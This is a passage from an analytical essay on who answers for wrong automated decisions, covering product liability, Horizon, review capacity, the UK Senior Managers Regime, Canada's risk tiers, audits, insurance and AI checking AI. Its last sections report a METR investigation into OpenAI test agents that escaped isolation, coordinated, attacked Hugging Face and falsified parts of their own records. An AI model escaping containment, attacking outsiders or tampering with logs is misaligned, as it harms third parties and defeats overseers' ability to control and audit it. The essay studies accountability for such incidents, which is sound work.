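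The EU directive favours the injured person more strongly. She can claim the full amount from any company liable under it, and the companies can argue afterwards about who reimburses whom. A manufacturer does not owe her less because someone else, such as the hospital, also made a mistake, and it cannot limit her claim by contract.

Outside such rules, companies usually share the cost according to contracts that the victims never see. British taxpayers have so far paid the Horizon bill. In January 2024 Paul Patterson, then Fujitsu's European chief, told members of parliament that the company was "morally obligated" to contribute. More than two years later Fujitsu had paid nothing and named no amount, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses*. The campaigner Lord Arbuthnot had asked for an interim payment of £700 million. Fujitsu said it was discussing its contribution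 with the government.

A moral obligation has no deadline, but no court can enforce it. A claim for breach of contract would face England's usual six-year limit, and Fujitsu replaced the first version of Horizon in 2010. Concealment might extend the period, but Fujitsu could reply that some Post Office employees knew about the bugs too. The Post Office has struggled to replace Horizon and has continued to award Fujitsu contracts worth hundreds of millions of pounds.

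### For and against liability without fault

The EU directive's recitals describe liability without fault (strict liability) as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. A developer can test and correct its software and spread the cost of errors over all its customers, whereas the person harmed often cannot see how the software works. Strict liability also avoids much of the argument over who knew what, so a victim could be paid while investigators were still looking for the person who ignored a warning.

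Businesses object to the cost. At a hearing in April 2026, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that the German bill could make products more expensive and Germany less attractive to businesses, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). He also thought the bill covered more than EU law required and protected trade secrets too little. The federation of consumer organisations wanted the bill to go further and include a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins. Wrong decisions cost just as much when the victims bear the losses, so higher prices alone are not a reason to reject the rule. But legal and expert fees add to the total cost, and a small developer may be unable to get insurance.

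Insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent errors. Suppose a test costing €300,000 would prevent 100 wrong decisions that cost people €5,000 each. A developer that has to pay the full €500,000 will run the test. If its insurer pays 80 per cent and charges the same premium whether or not it tests, the developer saves only €100,000 by testing, so it won't. Testing would save it money only if it bore more than 60 per cent of the losses. An insurer could require the test as a condition of cover, but it needs enough data to know which tests work, and few insurers have a long record of claims over AI-driven decisions.

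Strict liability for software could keep a worse system in use. Suppose software makes 50 wrong decisions in every 1,000 and staff make 80, and each error costs someone €5,000. If the agency must compensate every victim of a software error, it pays €250,000. If it must compensate victims of staff errors only when they can prove negligence, and a quarter of them can, it pays €100,000. The agency therefore has a financial reason to keep using staff, although they harm 30 more people.

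A legislature can remove that distortion by making the deployer pay for wrong decisions on the same terms whether a person or a program made them. Unjust enrichment already works this way, since an agency has to return money it had no right to take even if a clerk calculated the amount. Extending the principle to lost homes and jobs would cost much more, and courts would have to decide which refusals were wrong. That is harder to decide for a job, where an employer may have had several good candidates, than for a benefit whose conditions are written in law.

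## Whether human responsibility can keep pace with automated decisions

Someone has to find a wrong decision before anyone can be held accountable for it, and software can make decisions much faster than people can check them.

### The arithmetic of review

An agency that makes a million decisions a year would need about 104 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each decision, or about five to spend 30 seconds, if each reviewer works 1,600 hours a year.

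With R reviewers and N decisions a year, the number of minutes available for each decision is

t = 96,000 × R / N

If a share e of the decisions is wrong, the agency makes e × N mistakes. When volume grows and the staff does not, there are more mistakes and less time to catch each one. Suppose the agency keeps its 104 reviewers but now makes ten million decisions, up from one million, and 5 per cent are still wrong. Wrong decisions rise from 50,000 to 500,000, and the time for each review falls from ten minutes to one. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors in ten minutes but only 10 per cent in one, the errors they miss rise from 20,000 to 450,000. Those catch rates are invented, but missed errors will grow faster than volume whenever hurried reviewers catch a smaller share.

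Real systems have worked at this scale. Robodebt sent 20,000 notices a week, or just over a million a year. Ten minutes a file would not have been long enough for officers to phone an employer and wait for payslips, as they used to do. At two hours a file, the department would have needed 1,300 people. If the reported figures are right, Cigna's doctors were denying claims at a rate of 1.8 million a year, spending 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to 600 hours, less than half of one doctor's working year. At ten minutes each, the same claims would have required 188 doctors.

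Review costs less than one might expect from these numbers. If a reviewer costs £40,000 a year, 104 of them add about £4 to the cost of each decision, a small amount when the decision is about someone's rent. If they catch 30,000 errors a year, each error costs about £140 to catch. But if the software improved until only one decision in a thousand was wrong, the same staff would catch 600 errors a year at nearly £7,000 each, and each reviewer would see fewer than ten wrong files a year. Experiments on automation bias suggest that many people would stop looking carefully. Individual review is therefore best value when the software makes many errors, but an agency in that position should probably fix the software first.

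### Automating only what people can check

An agency could make only as many automated decisions as its staff can review properly. Twenty reviewers spending ten minutes on each file can handle 192,000 a year. If 300,000 people apply, 108,000 will still be waiting at the end of the first year, and the wait will harm some of them.

The limit is more practical if it covers only decisions that go against people. At ten minutes per request, reviewing all 52.8 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers decided in 2024 would take 5,500 people, while reviewing only the 4.1 million denials would take about 430. *When the audit trail shows up late*, Donaldson's post for the New Zealand consultancy Boost, gives the small example of Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality that automated only simple decisions on social assistance in 2017 and gave people their answers sooner.

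Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an agency respects such a limit. Donaldson describes a dispute in Denmark, where Amnesty International reported in 2024 that the benefits agency used more than sixty machine-learning models to flag suspected fraud. The agency said caseworkers always reviewed the flagged cases, but Amnesty objected that nobody outside the agency could verify this. An agency under pressure can also keep within the limit by cutting each review from ten minutes to thirty seconds. A regulator would have to test the reviewers with planted errors, or at least check which documents they opened.

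Commercial pressure also works against having people review every decision. The Mills Review, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned on the future of AI in retail finance, describes five levels of AI autonomy, according to Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). At the lowest level, AI helps when someone asks. At the fourth, it prepares the work and a human signs off the key steps, and at the fifth, it carries out approved actions while a human watches. A rule that people must review every decision would rule out the fifth level. The review expects that firms could move much further up this scale by 2030, and a firm that stays behind will have higher costs than its competitors.

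### Naming a responsible person in advance

Even if people cannot check every decision, one person can answer for the system that makes them. British finance has such a rule, the Senior Managers Regime. It grew out of a 2013 parliamentary inquiry into banking, which complained of an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", according to Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* (2022). The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most of the financial industry.

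Regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs at a firm, and the firm must keep a written statement of each person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's part of the business, the regulator can penalise that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The statement records in advance who is supposed to be in charge, which the Robodebt inquiries took years to work out. It is especially useful when an error surfaces late, because it shows who held the job at the time.

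The FCA has rarely penalised senior managers. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported that the FCA had opened 68 investigations in seven years, closed 35 and issued final notices to two people. Later figures come from a freedom of information reply, the FCA's *Reference Case Number*. Of 30 investigations into senior managers that the FCA closed between January 2022 and 2024, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 in no formal action. The FCA opened 12 investigations in 2022 and one in the part of 2024 the reply covers. Of the 23 still open, seven were mainly about honesty, integrity or reputation, and three about systems and controls.

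As with Robodebt, deception is easier to punish than poor supervision. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a fine and a ban for James Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, for recklessly approving a misleading letter to the regulator. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes the case as part of a trend towards cases about disclosure. In at least one case about a computer system, another regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 in 2023 for failing to supervise a supplier properly before a disastrous IT migration in 2018.

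The regime may be working despite the small number of penalties, because managers may be more careful when their own careers are at risk. A speaker quoted by Global Relay, a compliance news service, said that directors lose interest when they hear about fines on companies but listen when they could be fined or disqualified themselves. That is believable, but the enforcement figures cannot confirm it, because penalties would be rare whether managers had become more careful or the FCA had found their failings too hard to prove.

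For AI, it is also unclear what a manager has to do. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called for clearer rules. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the MPs wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA replied in October with examples of good and poor practice, but no new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their area, and that human oversight should be more than a formality. The FCA also found firms that had started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that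 the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. A manager whose lending software wrongly refuses one applicant in twenty still can't tell from the findings whether an annual test would be enough.

Naming one person as responsible can produce a scapegoat. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*, a law firm's guide, says that when misconduct occurs, regulators want to ensure that "somebody is held responsible". A firm could satisfy them by naming a manager who has the title but no power to delay a launch, pay for tests or switch the software off. She would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a system she could not control. The "reasonable steps" test gives her some protection, since she can show that she asked for the tests and the board refused. But it also protects managers who asked for many reports and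 acted on none.

Under New Zealand's social security law, Donaldson writes, an automated decision about benefits takes legal effect as the decision of a named official. This gives a claimant somebody to address. It would be unfair to blame that official for an error in a file she never saw, unless she had control over the system that produced the error.

Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reported that British regulators proposed in October 2026 to abolish the annual certification of about 139,000 less senior staff under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Senior managers would keep their duty of responsibility. Firms would still have to keep an up-to-date statement of who is responsible for what, but would no longer have to send revised versions to the regulators. This is probably sensible for most purposes, but if an error surfaces after six years,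 the regulator may have to rely on the firm's own copy of the old version. The consultation runs until 22 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), and final rules could follow later that year.

### Duties that rise with the stakes

Canada reserves the strictest checks for the decisions that could do the most harm. Since 2019, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into use. This questionnaire places the system in one of four tiers, based partly on how easily its effects can be reversed, from brief and reversible in the lowest tier to irreversible in the highest.

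Duties increase with the tier and include telling the people affected, publishing a plain description of the system, having experts review the design, and giving access to human review. In the top two tiers a human must make the final decision, and systems in the highest tier also need approval from the top of government. A department can therefore automate routine matters with few added duties and save its reviewers for decisions such as deportation.

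Good evidence on whether departments comply is hard to find. Donaldson counts Canada as a success because, after seven years, he has found no federal scandal like Robodebt on the public record. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the Horizon scandal was not on the public record seven years after that rollout began. The published assessments also omit any system that a department never assessed. To measure compliance, an auditor would have to list the systems departments use, compare that list with the published assessments, and check whether the promised reviews took place.

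Terry Carney, an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) that tiers of risk have no place in welfare. He gives the example of an Australian error in allocating earnings. When a fortnight's wages overlapped two benefit fortnights, the computer applied the law wrongly, and at least 100,000 people were paid too much or too little. Each mistake was small, so an official filling in a questionnaire might well have called the calculation low-risk. But an error of A$10 a fortnight, for example, would add up over five years to A$1,300 per person, or A$130 million across 100,000 people.

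He also doubts that officials can judge which harms are small. People living on very little may suffer more from an accusation of cheating, or from any debt, than better-off people would expect. He would base regulation on the harms themselves, including lost time and lost control over one's affairs.

His example is a good argument against scoring one decision at a time. It is less persuasive against tiers themselves, since a questionnaire could multiply the size of a likely error by the number of people and years it affects. Regulating by harm would also require setting priorities, because a regulator with 50 inspectors and 500 systems has to rank the systems to decide where to start.

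### Prevention or later correction

The four tiers are meant to prevent errors, while appeals, mass correction and liability deal with them afterwards. Carney thinks Australia relies too heavily on these later remedies. Since Robodebt, the country's new review tribunal has been able to refer systemic problems to the government and must publish its reasons in important cases. Carney welcomes these changes but points out that they depend on people bringing complaints, which few do. A scheme that produces 20,000 debts a week can do enormous harm before a tribunal decides a single complaint.

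Knowing about an error is also not enough to stop it. Cancelling some jobseekers' payments was mandatory under Australian law until an amendment in April 2022 gave officials discretion, but the automated compliance system went on as before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. At the rate Robodebt issued notices, ten months would have meant another 870,000.

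Carney is nearly as sceptical of the usual means of prevention. Public hearings before an independent body, like those for planning permission, would probably work, but he says governments have never seriously considered them because of the cost and delay. Consultation can come too late, because automated welfare schemes often begin as savings in a budget, and governments keep budgets secret. By the time the public hears of a scheme, the treasury has already counted the savings. Asking future users to help design the system can then become a way to approve what ministers have already decided. He suggests launching such schemes as trials, so that officials can still change them, but the finance department would have to accept that the savings may shrink.

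He wants a regulator with enforcement powers, and overseers who look for harm without waiting for complaints. The speed of these systems is a strong argument for this. But prevention cannot replace correction. HMRC piloted its Child Benefit checks and still suspended payments to thousands of eligible people, who then needed a quick way to get them back.

### Audits, insurance and compensation funds

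Institutions can also manage errors collectively, much as societies manage road accidents, instead of trying to attach a person to each decision. Audits are the strongest part of this approach because the work barely grows with the number of decisions. To estimate an error rate of about 5 per cent to within one percentage point, an auditor needs a random sample of roughly 1,825 files. Reviewing them at an hour each would take one person a little over a working year, whether the agency makes a million decisions or a hundred million.

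An audit of that size finds common faults without identifying the people they harmed, and it can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, the sample has a 17 per cent chance of containing at least one case, although the fault affects 100 people in every million.

Insurance guarantees that money is available to pay the people harmed, but AI errors are hard to insure. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a £10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totalling £100 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. If all 1,000 firms instead use the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the average annual loss is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and £10 billion in a year when the model fails. It would have to hold a lot of capital or refuse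 cover. The Mills Review raises a similar concern about finance, where many firms share the same AI suppliers, and concludes that supervising each firm separately is no longer enough. The FCA now recommends that firms consider cyber insurance, and Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises them to find out whether suitable cover is affordable.

A compensation fund could cover losses that private insurers will not. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries from a public scheme since 1974, and in return injured people mostly cannot sue. A similar fund for AI-driven decisions could charge deployers a levy. If an agency made a million decisions and 50,000 of them were wrong, with an average loss of £300 each, the levy would have to be £15 a decision to cover the losses. The fund could pay even after the developer had gone bankrupt or the limitation period had ended.

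With a flat levy, an agency that halved its error rate would still pay £15 million. If the fund set the levy in proportion to each agency's audited error rate, the same improvement would save the agency £7.5 million, though this would depend on good audits.

Neither insurance nor a fund requires anyone to explain what happened. An institution might treat the levy as a routine expense and keep making mistakes. Victims would also still have to show that the decisions about them were wrong, which may be impossible if the logs are gone. A fund would therefore work better if it had the power to demand records and publish the causes of its claims. Even then, compensation would not have satisfied the Robodebt families who wanted to know who had ignored the warnings.

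### AI systems that check other AI systems

The obvious way to keep up is to have a second AI system check the first, since software can read a million files as easily as a thousand. Suppose the first system makes a million decisions, 50,000 of them wrong, and the checker catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the correct ones. Human reviewers would then receive 64,000 files. At ten minutes each, seven people could handle them, compared with the 104 needed to review every file.

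The other 5,000 wrong decisions go through with two approvals, and nobody looks at them again. The number could be much higher if the two systems make the same mistakes, which may happen if they were trained on similar data. If both treat an unanswered letter as a sign of fraud, the checker will approve the decisions it should have caught. If it caught only 40 per cent of the errors, 30,000 wrong decisions would remain, and the agency might trust them more than before.

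In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that there was far too much material for the investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators did not notice some of the errors for some time, and expect that they missed others.

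The checkers also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found no case in which the model lied about the evidence but could not rule this out. Still, the investigators said they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and checking with a different developer's model would reduce the risk of shared faults.

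A third system could check the second, but somebody would then have to answer for the third. The chain has to end with people who chose the checker, know how many planted errors it catches, and can stop the process when it catches too few. This also applies to regulators that use AI. The FCA is developing an AI agent to help supervise around 9,000 small firms that report market transactions, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). If that agent overlooks a firm's false reports, the FCA will have to answer for it, because nobody else chose to rely on the agent.

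### Groups of AI agents

AI agents are the hardest case because there may be no single decision to review. An agent can take hundreds of steps, each harmless by itself, and pass part of the work to other agents. The attack that METR investigated shows how difficult it is to work out afterwards what agents did.

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. Many of these records were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Even a record of one million tokens would take a person about 50 hours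 to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, reading all 1,300 records to understand about a week of activity would take 40 years of full-time work.

METR's investigators believe they recovered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main channel, though some communication took place elsewhere. Times were approximate. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the falsifications METR found were small and easy to spot, but it may have missed others that were better hidden. Besides the missing records and forgetful witnesses of an ordinary investigation, METR had to allow for tampering by the software it was investigating.

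METR's report describes in detail what the agents did, but it does not establish who at OpenAI approved the test environment or who was supposed to be watching. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says it disclosed every important removal. The agreed scope excluded earlier incidents, later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation. METR took no payment, but it admits that it made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

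METR has since counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted a law to compel the kind of access after serious incidents that American transport accident investigators have. Such a law seems right where outsiders have been harmed, because a company that invites its investigators also decides what they may ask.

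On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state relies on its laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices. It wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

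California's complaint against OpenAI accuses the company of obstructing the state's inquiries and describes the attack as one of at least 80 incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its new safeguards and published reports. No court has tested the allegations.

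The case concerns the company's decision to run the tests in that way, so it does not depend on showing which of the 700 agents did what, or which employee made a mistake. OpenAI has said that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", which sounds like Matthias's responsibility gap. But the gap mostly disappears if the state can prove the company knew its agents might escape. The 80 incidents could be important evidence of that knowledge, depending on how many came before the attack. OpenAI's best answer would be that it took the precautions a careful laboratory would have taken with the knowledge available at the time.

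California has sued two OpenAI organisations but no individuals. A Florida lawsuit over ChatGPT also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Suing only the organisations avoids a long dispute about what one person knew, but makes it less likely that anyone will be held personally accountable.

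OpenAI launched all the agents in the July attack, so there was at least one obvious organisation to sue. Responsibility will be harder to assign when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose a benefits agency's agent asks the tax office's agent about a man's income, and the tax office's agent asks a payroll company's agent. One of them confuses him with somebody else, and his housing benefit stops within a minute. To find out whose agent made the mistake, an investigator would need to know which organisation each agent belonged to, what it had permission to do, and what it told the others. The FCA plans to work with AI laboratories and other regulators on a framework for agents in finance that covers identity, delegated authority and accountability. Given what METR found, the records should be kept where the agents cannot change them.
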